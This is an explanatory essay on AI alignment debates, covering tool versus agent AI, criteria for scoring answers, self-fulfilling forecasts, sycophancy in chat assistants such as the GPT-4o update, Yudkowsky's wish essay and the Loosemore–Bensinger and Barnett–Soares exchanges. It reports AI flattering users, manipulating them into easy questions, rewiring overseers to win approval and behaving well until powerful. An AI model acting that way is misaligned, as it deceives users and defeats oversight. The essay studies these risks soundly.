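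Karnofsky replied that ordinary software developers solve this sort of problem all the time. Google Maps doesn't process roads the way people think about them, but its display lets anyone judge a route. Yudkowsky offered a harder case, the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings. It blended 107 algorithms, and he thought people would struggle to explain its predictions. Karnofsky guessed that its developers had good displays for that purpose, but the two didn't settle the point.

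They also disagreed about what software normally does. Karnofsky saw tools as the default, since most programs he knew of present information to a person. Yudkowsky answered that people mostly notice the programs they interact with. Cars adjust their fuel mixture and computers move data around in memory without anyone's approval. He thought building a safe tool would take almost the same skills as building a safe agent.

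Karnofsky seems right that a program built to his sketch would have no motive to deceive, but the sketch doesn't remove the need to understand the reader. Google Maps' designers knew that travellers care about time, distance and tolls, so they could build one display for everyone. One commenter on the exchange observed that a general system would need a suitable display for every question. A course of tablets affects the patient's liver, savings and sleep, and also the pharmacist's schedule. No one could read a complete list of its effects, so the program has to omit most of them, and its rule for what to omit has to reflect what this patient would want to know.

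### Three ways to score an answer

The forum commenter Viliam_Bur gave an example of the harm a system could do if it chose its reports by their effects. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system replies that there is no way, that death is certain and near, and that this forecast is 99.999% reliable. The patient despairs and dies soon afterwards, so the forecast is correct and the disease is gone without any spending.

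Another commenter objected that the system contradicts itself by telling the patient that the disease won't go away and then counting death as getting rid of it. Viliam_Bur answered that the system only needs a rule that prefers technically correct answers and, among those, ones that take few resources. Someone could easily write such a rule and think it reasonable.

Yudkowsky used the example to compare three criteria. A system could prefer answers that make the user's beliefs accurate, lead to good results, or make the user happy. The invented scores below, from 0 to 1, show which answer a system would choose under each criterion for a patient with a serious but treatable disease.

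| Answer | Accuracy of the patient's beliefs | Health outcome | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A full, true answer, with the risks and the treatments | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| A bare prognosis that makes the patient give up | **0.99** | 0 | 0.10 |
| A false scare that gets the patient into treatment | 0.20 | **0.95** | 0.30 |
| False reassurance that nothing is wrong | 0.10 | 0.20 | **0.95** |

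The full, truthful answer doesn't get a perfect score for accuracy, because it contains a lot of information and the patient will misremember some of it. "You will die soon" scores higher, because it is easy to remember and the patient's despair makes it come true. The false scare leads to slightly better health than the truth, because a frightened patient doesn't miss appointments. False reassurance is the most pleasant to hear.

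When answers are ranked by accuracy, good results or satisfaction alone, the full answer comes second, each time behind a different bad answer. A system that uses only one of these criteria will therefore always choose a bad answer over the full one.

### Adding the scores together

An obvious fix is to combine the three scores. With equal weights, the full answer averages 0.73, the false scare 0.48, the false reassurance 0.42 and the bare prognosis 0.36. The full answer stays highest unless satisfaction gets more than about 61% of the total weight, accuracy more than 68%, or health more than 80%.

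But this works only because the table has four rows. A capable system would consider far more answers, including ones that are mostly true. Suppose one of them gives the same advice as the full answer but exaggerates the chance of a cure. The patient is happier and sticks to the treatment a little better, and the answer scores 0.65, 0.92 and 0.80. Its average is 0.79, which is higher than the full answer's.

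The designers could respond by giving accuracy 60% of the weight and the other two 20% each. The full answer now scores 0.76 and the exaggeration 0.73. But a milder exaggeration, with scores of 0.75, 0.91 and 0.70, gets 0.77, so exaggeration wins again. In a weighted sum, enough comfort can make up for inaccuracy, so the system will search for small falsehoods that add more to the total through comfort than they take away through inaccuracy.

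Errors in the scores cause a separate problem, because the system can only estimate how an answer will turn out. Suppose it considers 10,000 bad answers that all deserve a score of 0.40, and its estimates are typically off by about 0.10 in either direction. Most of the estimates will be close, but the highest will be nearly 0.39 too high on average, so that answer will appear to score about 0.79. The system will then choose it over a full answer that deserves 0.73. Searching through more answers makes this worse, because the largest overestimate tends to grow with the number of answers.

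The designers could also use a rule that doesn't weigh false beliefs against health. The system would first discard every answer that leaves the patient with a false belief, then choose the remaining answer that leads to the best health. Most people probably expect something close to this from a good doctor. In the original table, the rule removes the scare and the reassurance, then selects the full answer, which scores 0.90 for health, over the bare prognosis, which scores 0.

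But a strict version of the rule would discard the full answer too, because the patient will misunderstand part of it. The designers have to specify which false beliefs matter. A patient who forgets the name of an enzyme is no worse off, while one who thinks the tablets are optional may die. The designers also have to decide what "health" means, since some patients would accept a shorter life to spend fewer months in hospital. And some people don't want to hear the odds at all. Nobody could have learned that from the table, because it has no column for what this patient wanted to know.

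### Answers that make themselves true

The bare prognosis scores well on accuracy partly because it changes what happens. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) illustrates this with a toy example in which a company will earn 6 if nobody sees a profit forecast. If investors and customers see one, the company earns 70% of 6 plus 60% of the predicted profit. A forecast of 6 therefore leads to a profit of 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8, so the forecast is too low.

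To be right in public, the system has to find a number x that stays correct after people have read it:

x = 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × x, which gives x = 10.5

A system rewarded for public accuracy would announce 10.5. The announcement would raise the company's profit by three-quarters, and the forecast would look perfect to the investors.

This company has only one self-fulfilling forecast, but a patient may have several, as Heitzig's startup founder did. Suppose a patient has an 85% chance of survival with treatment and a 5% chance without it. If the patient accepts treatment after hearing "85%" but refuses it after hearing "5%", either forecast would be correct.

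A common way of scoring forecasts favours the worse of the two. The penalty is the square of the difference between the forecast and what happens, with survival counted as 1 and death as 0. A forecast of 85% has an average penalty of 0.85 × 0.15² + 0.15 × 0.85² = 0.1275, and a forecast of 5% has an average penalty of 0.05 × 0.95² + 0.95 × 0.05² = 0.0475. The hopeless forecast scores better because death is nearly certain once the patient has given up, and near-certain outcomes are easy to predict.

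*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* mentions that an oracle could also improve its accuracy by manipulating people into asking easy, useless questions.

Forum members disagreed about whether a real system would behave like this. Some argued that a programmer would have to deliberately make the system consider the effects of its own answers and pick the one with the best effects. Others replied that a good predictor treats its own output as one more fact about the world, so it might take those effects into account without anyone planning it. Karnofsky's description of his program doesn't settle this. In a comment reposted with *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, one commenter asks whether the prediction step should work out what happens if people carry out an action, or what happens if the computer recommends it. In the patient's case, answering the first question means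 predicting what the tablets will do, while answering the second also means predicting how the patient will react to the advice.

Armstrong and O'Rourke propose scoring each answer as if nobody would read it, by rewarding the system only on rare, random occasions when its answer stays hidden.

### When training rewards approval

The disinterested predictor that Bengio and colleagues describe would avoid the problem by never learning from what happens after someone reads its output. Companies train chat assistants in nearly the opposite way, on people's ratings of their replies. A second model learns to predict those ratings, and the assistant learns to produce replies with high predicted ratings. This is a form of reinforcement learning, or training by reward.

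Karnofsky saw that this weakened his earlier view. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he wrote that he had once thought the difference between tools and agents might explain why so few AI experts were worried. He explained in a longer personal document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, that reinforcement learning might make an effective agent much easier to build than an effective tool, and that modern methods made it very hard to see how a system reached its conclusions. He still thought the tool approach had some potential but saw a greater risk that it wouldn't be feasible.

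A chat assistant writes its answer directly rather than choosing a plan and then describing it. Training rewards the text itself, so it can favour whatever wording people like best, whether or not it is true. The result is sycophancy, which is the table's satisfaction criterion applied in real products.

Even a slight preference for flattery among raters can lead training to produce an assistant that flatters. Suppose 60 out of 100 raters can't tell that a pleasant answer is wrong and choose it over a correct but unwelcome one. The pleasant answer then has the higher expected reward, so training pushes the assistant towards giving it every time, not just 60% of the time. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that people sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one, and that the models that predict their ratings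 sometimes scored the sycophantic answer higher too.

OpenAI ran into this after it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

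The update had added a reward based on users clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down. OpenAI said the changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check" (quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*). The company already combined several signals, and adding one that looked useful shifted the balance, which can happen with a weighted sum. A thumbs-down often means that an answer was bad, but users click right after reading, when false reassurance still feels like good news. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* reports that OpenAI gave too much weight to this immediate approval and too little to what users prefer over longer periods. The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* adds that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the effect stronger.

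Checking the model before release didn't help, because one of the checks had the same weakness as the training. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts that some testers found the model slightly "off", but nobody had told them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI also tested the new version on some users while others kept the old one. The users liked the new version, which persuaded the company to release it. Because this trial measured approval, it couldn't show that the model had become too good at winning approval.

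OpenAI's account covers one failure and doesn't show how often the model gave a wrong answer to please someone. Experiments give a better idea of the size of the problem. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro by asking them questions about mathematics and medicine and then disputing their answers. The models gave way in 58% of cases. In 44% of cases, the model replaced a wrong answer with a right one, perhaps because it had noticed its mistake. The worrying cases are the 15% in which a mistaken user persuaded the model to abandon a right answer for a wrong one.

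In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared personal advice from 11 models with advice from people and found that the models endorsed what the user had done 49% more often. Some of the test cases came from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were at fault. Even when the forum had agreed that the writer was at fault, the models sided with the writer about half the time.

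They then ran experiments with more than 2,400 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI. People who got sycophantic replies became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the sycophantic AI more and were keener to use it again. The researchers measured what people said they would do, not whether they reconciled, and newer models have since come out. Still, the pattern matches the false reassurance in the table, where satisfaction rises while the outcome gets worse.

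Developers could ask for ratings later, once users know how things turned out. A patient who put off treatment because of false reassurance would probably rate the answer poorly a year later. This would work well for tax questions, where users eventually learn from the tax office whether the answer was right, but less well for quarrels. Someone who takes an AI's advice not to apologise may lose the friend and still believe the advice was good.

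## The argument about wishes taken literally, and the objection that intelligence prevents it

Designers who patch the criterion for scoring answers after each bad answer may never finish, because every patch leaves other bad answers that score well. Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) makes this argument about wishes in general. The machine in the essay has no mind, so neither malice nor misunderstanding can explain the bad outcomes.

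### The mother in the burning building

This imaginary machine, the Outcome Pump, contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. If you choose heads and then flip a coin, you will see heads. You can also give each outcome its own chance of a reset. If heads triggers a reset 99% of the time and tails only 1% of the time, the odds for a fair coin become 99 to 1 in favor of tails. To maximize something, you make a reset less likely the more of it there is. You don't have to know how the result will come about.

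Suppose you use a wheelchair and your elderly mother is inside a burning building. The pump doesn't take instructions in English, but it has scanners, so you hold up her photograph and make a reset less likely the farther she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and flings her body high into the air, far from the centre.

The pump also has an Emergency Regret Button. Pressing it makes a reset almost certain, which should steer the pump away from any future that would upset the user enough to press it. But a burning beam falls on the user before they can reach the button. The pump treats a future in which the user can't press the button the same as one in which they don't want to.

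The same wish can be harmless with a weak pump and deadly with a strong one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without the pump there is a 1 in 10 chance that a firefighter carries your mother 30 metres from the centre, and a 1 in 100,000 chance that an explosion throws her 100 metres from it. For every 10 metres she ends up from the centre, a weak pump doubles the chance that it lets the outcome stand, and a strong pump multiplies that chance by ten.

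| Pump | Weight of the rescue | Weight of the explosion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.1 × 2³ = 0.8 | 0.00001 × 2¹⁰ ≈ 0.01 | The rescue is about 78 times as likely |
| Strong | 0.1 × 10³ = 100 | 0.00001 × 10¹⁰ = 100,000 | The explosion is 1,000 times as likely |

Someone who had tried only the weak pump would think that distance was a perfectly good way to describe a rescue.

You could add a condition that the building must not explode, but then your mother might fall from an upstairs window and break her neck. You could forbid that too, but the walls might crumble until there is no building for her to be inside, or a rescue worker might carry out her body after the fire. You rule out each event because you can foresee that she would die, but your conditions don't specify that her death is the problem. You are only giving the pump your judgments of particular events, and there are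 endlessly many to judge.

It would be better to specify that she must survive, but she could survive with terrible burns, so you have to mention her health, and then her state of mind. You would probably accept the death of the family dog to save her, but not the death of a neighbour. Yudkowsky also asks whether saving her would be worth losing every existing copy of a piece by Bach. A complete description of such judgements would be finite but very long, and you can't tell in advance which parts of it the pump will make relevant. He concludes that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

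The wish sounds safer than it is because people don't consider plans they find appalling. Yudkowsky compares this with a mistake in biology. Some early biologists thought only of solutions they would have used themselves, so they expected natural selection for small populations to produce animals that held back from breeding. When researchers imposed such selection in the laboratory, they got cannibalism, with young females as the main victims.

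The essay divides genies into three kinds. Some share all your standards of judgement, so you can safely say, "I wish for you to do what I should wish for." You don't even need to say anything, because such a genie would already have the values that led to your wish. With others, including the Outcome Pump, no wish is safe. The rest, like the weak pump in the table, aren't powerful or intelligent enough to bring about the stranger outcomes.

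Yudkowsky's conclusion is most convincing for a device that searches through every possible future guided only by the wish. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that developers can instead aim for an AI that follows instructions in safe ways. Its most important motivations would be the ones that make it reject options for rogue behaviour, and mistakes in its other values would matter less. For example, a rescue robot that would only ever walk in and carry people out wouldn't need views on music.

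### Pleasure and smiling faces

Bostrom calls what the pump does perverse instantiation, which means satisfying the stated goal in a way that defeats the intention behind it. Richard Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, collects and attacks several well-known examples. One comes from the psychologist Gary Marcus, who wrote in 2012 that an all-powerful computer programmed to maximise human pleasure might put everybody on an intravenous drip of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward.

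In another example, Yudkowsky imagines programmers who train a neural network to tell smiling human faces from frowning ones, then use it as an AI's measure of human happiness. The network might also classify a microscopic drawing of a smile as a smiling face. If so, a superintelligence (a system far more intelligent than any person) could score highest by covering the galaxy with such drawings. Even a million training photographs might not prevent this if none of them showed a microscopic drawing. If the programmers excluded drawings, the AI would instead make as many smiling human faces as the available matter allowed.

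### When the wish is a question

Suppose you ask an oracle, "How can I get my mother as far from the building as possible?" and it answers, "Blow up the gas main." You can reject the plan before anything happens, just as the patient using Karnofsky's program could reject going without treatment. You would never have thought of this plan, but you can see what is wrong with it as soon as you hear it.

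An oracle can therefore be as literal as the pump and do no harm, as long as its user can recognise a bad answer. The explosion is easy to recognise as one. "Tell her to climb out of the upstairs window" sounds like something a firefighter might say, but she could break her neck that way too. To reject it, the user would have to know how far the drop is and what she would land on. Including these facts in the answer would make it much safer, though the user might have less than a minute to read it.

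An oracle that chooses answers by how rarely users reject them will favour answers whose faults users can't see, just as the pump favoured futures in which nobody could press the Regret Button. The patient in the disease example believed the forecast that killed him, so he didn't reject it.

### Loosemore's objection

The AI researcher Bill Hibbard replied to the smiling-faces story in 2006 by pointing out that it requires an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a tiny drawing from a human face. Loosemore turns this reply into a general argument. He considers a version of the story in which a machine decides that the best way to make people happy is to rewire their brains so that they enjoy sitting in jars. Most of us would doubt the sanity of a person who seriously proposed this, and Loosemore asks why anybody should call a machine superintelligent when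 it does so.

In an earlier article, he had argued that a machine that made this mistake would make others too. If it couldn't tell "maximize human pleasure" from putting everyone on a drip, it would also misunderstand most other subtle things about the world. It might not even realise that a million amps would fry its own circuits.

Loosemore later added that human writing about happiness is full of complications. People want a say in what happens to them, they change their minds, and they may not want to be happy all the time. A machine would need to follow equally subtle reasoning to outwit people planning to unplug it. Loosemore asked why it should pass every other test of this kind and fail the one about happiness "like a village idiot".

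In his 2014 paper, Loosemore attributes the mistake to what he calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. He says the disaster stories assume that once an AI has reached a conclusion, it can't consider that its reasoning went wrong, however strong the evidence. He argues that an intelligent machine would know that its reasoning is fallible, that abstract words such as "happiness" have unclear boundaries, that its probabilities contain errors, and that it often has to cut short a search that might have led to a different answer. Its programmers' protest that the drip is obviously not what they meant would be further evidence of an error. Loosemore thinks no coherent system could know all this and still carry on.

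*Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, Loosemore's longer version for LessWrong, adds that a machine that ignores overwhelming evidence about the drip presumably ignored such evidence throughout its development. It would have made one absurd mistake after another and never learned enough to become superintelligent.

His objection, set out as premises, is:

1. To threaten humanity, a system must understand the world, including people, well enough to outwit everybody who tries to stop it.
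2. A system that treats a compulsory drip as the way to make people happy, although it has every reason to think this is an error, is failing badly at reasoning.
3. It reasons about other subjects in the same way, so it will fail badly at those too.
4. A system that fails badly at many subjects will not become powerful enough to threaten humanity.
5. Therefore no system will both threaten humanity and make the mistake in premise 2.

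Loosemore thinks people overlook this because they picture only one kind of AI, which reasons with explicit statements and picks the plan that scores highest on a single utility function. In that design, one badly written line can ruin everything. He prefers a design in which huge numbers of small elements adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as possible. The drip would then have to fit with everything the system knew about consent, protest and boredom as well as with the word "pleasure". Loosemore points out that nobody has built a machine of the first kind that reasons as well as a person. He thinks human minds work the second way, which gives that design about seven billion working examples.

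He had good reason to think his opponents were describing a failure to understand. The paper quotes Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm's 2012 description of a "Golem Genie" that "recognizes only precise specifications of rules and values", and such a machine doesn't sound able to follow a conversation.

*Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity* (Bundy, 2016) makes the related argument that AI is dangerous when machines are too dumb, and that dumb machines threaten individual people but not humanity. Even if Loosemore is right that a literal-minded machine could never take over the world, it could still give a patient who asks about hay-fever tablets a true answer that leads her to take the wrong medicine.

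### Bensinger's reply

Rob Bensinger, a LessWrong writer, answered Loosemore's earlier article in 2013 with the slogan that the genie knows but doesn't care. As he states the objection, an AI that can't understand "Be Friendly" is too stupid to be dangerous, and if an AI can understand it, the designers only have to tell it to be friendly. He replies that an AI could understand the instruction perfectly and still have nothing in its design that makes it act on that understanding.

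A con artist can understand exactly what his victim wants and use that knowledge to rob her. Similarly, people know that sexual desire evolved because it leads to children, but many use contraception anyway. Understanding what produced their desires hasn't given them the goal of having as many children as possible.

Yudkowsky's essay on wishes concerns how much information it takes to specify what a superintelligence should want. In May 2024, he added a note saying that the essay makes no claim about what an AI could understand. He calls it obviously false that a superintelligence would struggle to predict human values.

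It may seem that designers could solve this by telling the AI to do what they mean. Bensinger considers three ways to build human wants into a machine:

- Through meaning: the designers build a system that works out what any instruction really means and obeys it. Then they tell it, "Satisfy my preferences."
- Through preference in general: the designers give the system a method for discovering what people want, and build it to satisfy whatever it discovers.
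- Through our particular preferences: the designers work out what people want and write it into the system themselves.

In the burning building, a system of the first kind would infer from "Get my mother out!" that you want her alive. A system built around preference in general could learn this by studying you, even if you said nothing. The last method would require the programmers to know before the fire that people want their mothers rescued alive, along with everything else that might matter in a rescue.

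Bensinger raises several difficulties with having the AI work out what people mean, which looks like the easiest approach because it leaves programmers the least to specify. Programmers can't start by telling the AI to understand what they mean, because it would have to understand that instruction first. There may also be no single method for finding meanings, since "meaning" could cover thousands of separate problems and the concepts people use rarely have exact definitions. And to work out what someone means, a system may already need to know a great deal about what people want. The railway clerk could interpret a question about the Windsor train only because he knew what travellers usually want. If most instructions are like that, designers can't solve the problem of meaning before the problem of preferences.

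A system that understands an instruction can also carry it out in many ways. Bensinger applies this to answering questions, because a responsible answer depends on goals and intentions that the speaker hasn't stated. A system that doesn't already understand and care about human values may misread those goals, or read them correctly and give them the wrong weight. An oracle might know that the guest making tea wants fresh milk and still answer "yes" about the sour carton, if it judges answers only by whether they are literally true.

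The main difficulty Bensinger raises is timing. He imagines programmers writing the first version of an AI, the "seed", which improves itself until it becomes superintelligent. They might include the instruction, "When you are clever enough to understand good values, adopt them." But the seed won't yet understand "good values", so the programmers have to supply a test for recognising them. If the test is slightly wrong, the AI will become very good at finding whatever passes it. By then it could explain exactly what the programmers had meant, but too late to help them write the seed.

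His reply also rests on several premises:

1. A system's beliefs about what people want are one thing, and the criterion by which it chooses plans is another.
2. Better beliefs about what people want won't change the criterion unless the criterion already makes the system act on those beliefs.
3. People have to set the criterion in the first version, before the system can understand what they mean by it.
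4. They may get it wrong.
5. Therefore a system could come to understand exactly what people meant and still choose plans that they would hate.

### What the reply proves

The first two premises establish that a system can understand a goal without adopting it. This answers Loosemore if he is claiming that a powerful AI can't act against what its makers meant. But Bensinger's conclusion is only that a system could do this, which leaves open how often it would.

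That depends on how likely the criterion is to be wrong in a way that matters, how likely tests are to miss the error if it is, and how likely the system is to become too powerful to correct if they do. If each probability is 50%, the chance of disaster is 12.5%. If each is 90%, it is about 73%, and if each is 10%, it is 0.1%. The argument is valid in all three cases.

Bensinger gives reasons for pessimism. Far more people were working on making AI capable than on giving it good values. Intelligence helps with almost any goal and good values help with very few, so developers have a motive to increase intelligence whatever they want. It is also easier to reward a machine for being right about the world than for making good moral choices, because developers can check its beliefs against the world. These reasons justify concern, but they don't provide a probability. The first describes how people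 were spending their time in 2013, and the last depends on how developers train their systems. Language models, for instance, learn much about what people mean before anybody trains them to follow instructions, which makes the third premise less secure than it looked when Bensinger wrote.

A forum member who followed the argument thought the two sides had different machines in mind. Bensinger's machine keeps its goals separate from its knowledge, so an error in the goals can survive any amount of learning. Loosemore's machine uses the same process for both, and he wondered what could stop its knowledge from correcting its goals. Each writer's conclusion follows fairly well from his description of the machine, but neither could point to a working superintelligence to show whose description was right.

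### Loosemore's answer

Loosemore complained that Bensinger had answered an argument he never made, that an AI too stupid to understand "be friendly" is too stupid to be dangerous. He had objected that the disaster stories describe a system that behaves incoherently on one subject and brilliantly on every other. He thought anyone who believed in such a system should have to show that it was possible.

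Loosemore gave the example of a superintelligent gardener with the goal of picking strawberries. Its planning system produces a plan to use a flamethrower. The gardener knows everything about strawberries, so it can predict that it will deliver smears of charcoal to the kitchen, where people are shouting at it to stop. It also knows that the plan is the result of bad programming. Loosemore said that if the gardener goes ahead, it is acting as though its planning system were always right, which is what he meant by the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility.

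He accepted that certain planning methods would produce such behaviour. But he expected them to produce it all the time, so that no machine using them would learn enough to outsmart humanity.

The flamethrower is a bad plan even by the gardener's own standard, assuming the gardener is supposed to deliver edible strawberries. The drip, by contrast, is a good plan by the standard of a machine whose criterion is the amount of pleasure people feel, if it produces more pleasure than anything else would. Even if the machine treated all its predictions as fallible, it could still rank plans by expected pleasure, because the criterion isn't a prediction that evidence could prove false.

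A forum comment in the discussion headed *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* makes the same distinction. According to this comment, Yudkowsky expects the AI to understand people's protests and realise that its programmers now see its goal as a mistake. The protests don't change what it does, because nobody programmed it to want what its programmers want.

Another commenter, under Loosemore's essay, imagined programmers who try to define benevolence in code but get a slightly wrong definition, B001. The AI works out that they would have preferred B002. The commenter asked why a machine built to maximise B001 would switch. Loosemore replied that this only repeated the standard story, and that his essay was about this gap between the code and what people mean. But the essay explains the gap as an error in the machine's reasoning, and the machine in this example has made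 no such error.

The argument about development has a similar weakness. Designers would probably notice if a machine misunderstood ordinary words, because it would make mistakes from the start, but a machine with the wrong criterion might behave well for years. While an AI is weak, the easiest way for it to produce smiles may be to help people and tell them jokes, so its designers see what they hoped for. It would start making microscopic drawings only when it had the power, just as the rescue in the burning building turned into an explosion only when the pump was strong. Loosemore's argument therefore works much better against a machine that doesn't understand "pleasure" than against one that understands it but has the wrong criterion.

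His best answer is to add code that, before the AI acts, compares its plan with what the programmers say they intended and stops it if the two don't match. The stories are supposed to show that an AI could go wrong even if its makers did their best, and he thinks their best would surely include such a check. Because the check is part of the goal, the AI would have no more reason to evade it than any other part. This doesn't contradict Bensinger's second premise, because the check makes the criterion depend on what people want.

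Yudkowsky called such a check "an extremely good idea", but he worried that an AI built to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains so that they approved of its plans. Loosemore asks why the AI would rewire their brains before asking whether they wanted that. In the longer essay, he says Yudkowsky assumes that efficiency must override every other instruction, when a designer could easily give it a low priority. He seems right. If the rule is to get permission before doing anything to anyone, rewiring the programmers first breaks it.

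One critic pointed out that even with this rule, the designers must decide which mismatches between plan and intention are serious. A check that is too strict will stop the AI whenever it tries anything new, and one that is too loose will miss some plans that people would hate.

The programmers' approval also depends on how the AI describes its plan. If it asks, "May I make sure that everyone feels content for the rest of their lives?", they might well agree without realizing that they had approved the drip. For their approval to be informed, the AI would have to mention the drip, because it matters to them. An AI built to act would then face the same problem as an oracle, because it would have to work out which of the many true things about its plan the programmers would want to know.

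## What language models show about understanding a request and acting on it

Language models have become fairly good at judging what people would object to in a plan. If you tell one that your mother is in the burning building and propose blowing up the gas main to get her out, it will probably object that she would die, even though nobody gave it a rule about explosions. After OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, people began to ask whether Yudkowsky and his colleagues should expect alignment to be easier.

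The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that they should, in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). He was writing about Yudkowsky, Bensinger and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had a different name when Karnofsky criticised it in 2012.

### A model's answers as the specification

Barnett points out that a system could understand human values perfectly and still be useless for scoring outcomes, because it might lie or refuse to answer. A system that gave honest scores could also ignore them when it acted. His argument therefore involves understanding human values, giving honest scores, and acting on those scores as three separate achievements.

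| Achievement | What it takes | In the burning building |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | The system contains an accurate picture of what people want | It could predict that the explosion would horrify you |
| Specification | People can get a reliable verdict on any outcome | It tells you that the explosion is a bad outcome |
| Motivation | The system chooses what to do by that verdict | It sends in a firefighter |

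He grants that MIRI never expected a superintelligence to lack understanding, and he doesn't claim that GPT-4 is motivated by human values. His claim is about specification:

1. MIRI's writers thought it would be hard to specify a function that scores outcomes as people would, because human values are complex.
2. GPT-4 can already tell good outcomes from bad ones nearly as well as an average person, and it gives its verdicts in words that anyone can read.
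3. Programmers could therefore use the answers of a similar, later model as the function.
4. So one of the two obstacles MIRI described, specification, is smaller than MIRI thought, even if motivation is as hard as ever.

Barnett argues that Yudkowsky's essay on wishes set no higher standard than an average person's judgement, answering the possible objection that this isn't good enough to guide a superintelligence. The essay described the difficulty as capturing all the judgements that you would make, and those are already in your head.

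### Predicting a preference and having it

Yudkowsky replied that a superintelligence would have no trouble predicting human values, an answer he later added to his essay on wishes. He says complexity instead makes it harder to give an AI the right preferences. The more complex a goal is, the less likely a system is to end up with it by luck. If a goal takes 20 yes-or-no choices to specify, a process that made those choices at random would get them all right about once in a million attempts, compared with half the time for a goal that takes a single choice.

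A forum member suggested Barnett might answer that programmers no longer need to spell out the complex goal and only need a short piece of code that asks GPT what is good. Barnett accepted this summary as reasonably accurate. A critic replied that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers" is a short instruction too, and nobody thinks it solves alignment. Others thought this comparison unfair because a stranger on the phone is slow and knows nothing about the decision, while a language model can read the system's whole train of thought and comment on every step.

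Another commenter made what seems the most useful point in this exchange, that the complexity of a goal depends on what the system already knows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it would take a million bits to describe human values from scratch, but that a trained model already contains a million concepts, one of which is "what the user meant". Picking out that concept takes only about 20 bits, which supports Barnett's position. But "what the user will approve of" may be another concept in the same model that also takes 20 bits to pick out, in which case training would not favor the right one for being simpler.

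Training can distinguish between two goals only if they lead to different behaviour. A commenter replying to Barnett returned to Bensinger's point that beliefs are easier to check than values, because reality "bites back" only against false beliefs. In the commenter's example, programmers want an AI to fill the universe with diamonds, but it acquires the goal of calculating digits of pi. If it also comes to believe that working on diamonds is the best way to get more digits in the end, it will behave just like the AI they wanted, so training has nothing to correct.

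The forum member 1a3orn objected that developers can make training penalise bad preferences as strongly as they like. If half of the examples reward a system for treating people well, bad preferences reduce its reward as much as false beliefs do. A model that has learned never to lie, even to a murderer looking for his victim, will lose reward on the examples where it should lie, and so learn finer distinctions. This works for any mistake that appears in the examples and that the people marking them can recognise, but not for the pi calculator's mistake, which appears only after training.

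Soares thought the hard part was specifying a goal that stays good when a powerful system pursues it as far as it can. He had no doubt that a model could work out whom to call when a woman is in labour and the car has a flat tyre. But suppose a model misjudges one outcome in a million. Someone who tests it on a hundred dilemmas will almost certainly find no errors, but a system that searches a billion outcomes will come across about a thousand misjudged ones, and it may rank one of them first.

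Barnett asked whether ordinary people could do any better. Soares answered that they couldn't directly, but that careful people could indirectly, for instance by setting up a process to work out what is worth pursuing. He agreed that an indirect method like this was probably the right solution to specification. But he warned that pointing a superintelligence at a model's picture of human judgement would probably turn out much worse than pointing it at careful humans, because small flaws in the picture would grow as the system reasoned further from it.

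### What the older essays claimed

Much of the argument was about what MIRI had said before 2023. Barnett cites a 2017 talk in which Soares used the scene from *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as a fictional picture of AI, and said the first problem was that Mickey's objective left out other things Mickey cared about. Soares had also written in a 2016 paper that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task".

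MIRI's defenders could point to its 2017 technical agenda, which says that it isn't enough for a system to be smart enough to work out the intended goals, because designers must also build it to pursue them. But the same passage calls it implausible, if not impossible, to write out people's full intentions in a form a machine can read. The agenda therefore supports both Barnett's view that MIRI saw two problems and MIRI's view that understanding was never supposed to solve both. A footnote in Barnett's post notes that Soares has long thought most of the difficulty lies in pointing a powerful system at any chosen target.

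Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected AI to handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 before it could match people at science in general. This weakens the timing argument in Bensinger's 2013 essay, because developers can use an AI's understanding of language while the AI is still too weak to do much harm.

That essay also assumed that programmers would write the AI's goal in code. Developers don't write a utility function for a language model. They adjust billions of numbers until the model's outputs improve, and whatever steers its behaviour is somewhere in those numbers. So the essay's argument about a flawed line of code doesn't apply directly to a language model. Its more general point, that understanding what people want doesn't make a system pursue it, still applies.

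A year later, Barnett restated his case more simply. He wrote that around 2015, many people on LessWrong expected a general AI to follow its stated goal rigidly to some absurd extreme, but that current language models usually do what the user meant. This is a claim about behaviour, so tests can check it.

### Good understanding with the wrong motives

In *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020), AI researcher Richard Ngo expects very capable systems to understand the intentions behind our instructions well, rather than take the instructions literally. His main worry is that training will give them motives nobody intended, so that they understand what we want but don't care. For instance, if gathering resources helps with nearly every task a system trains on, the system might come to want resources for their own sake.

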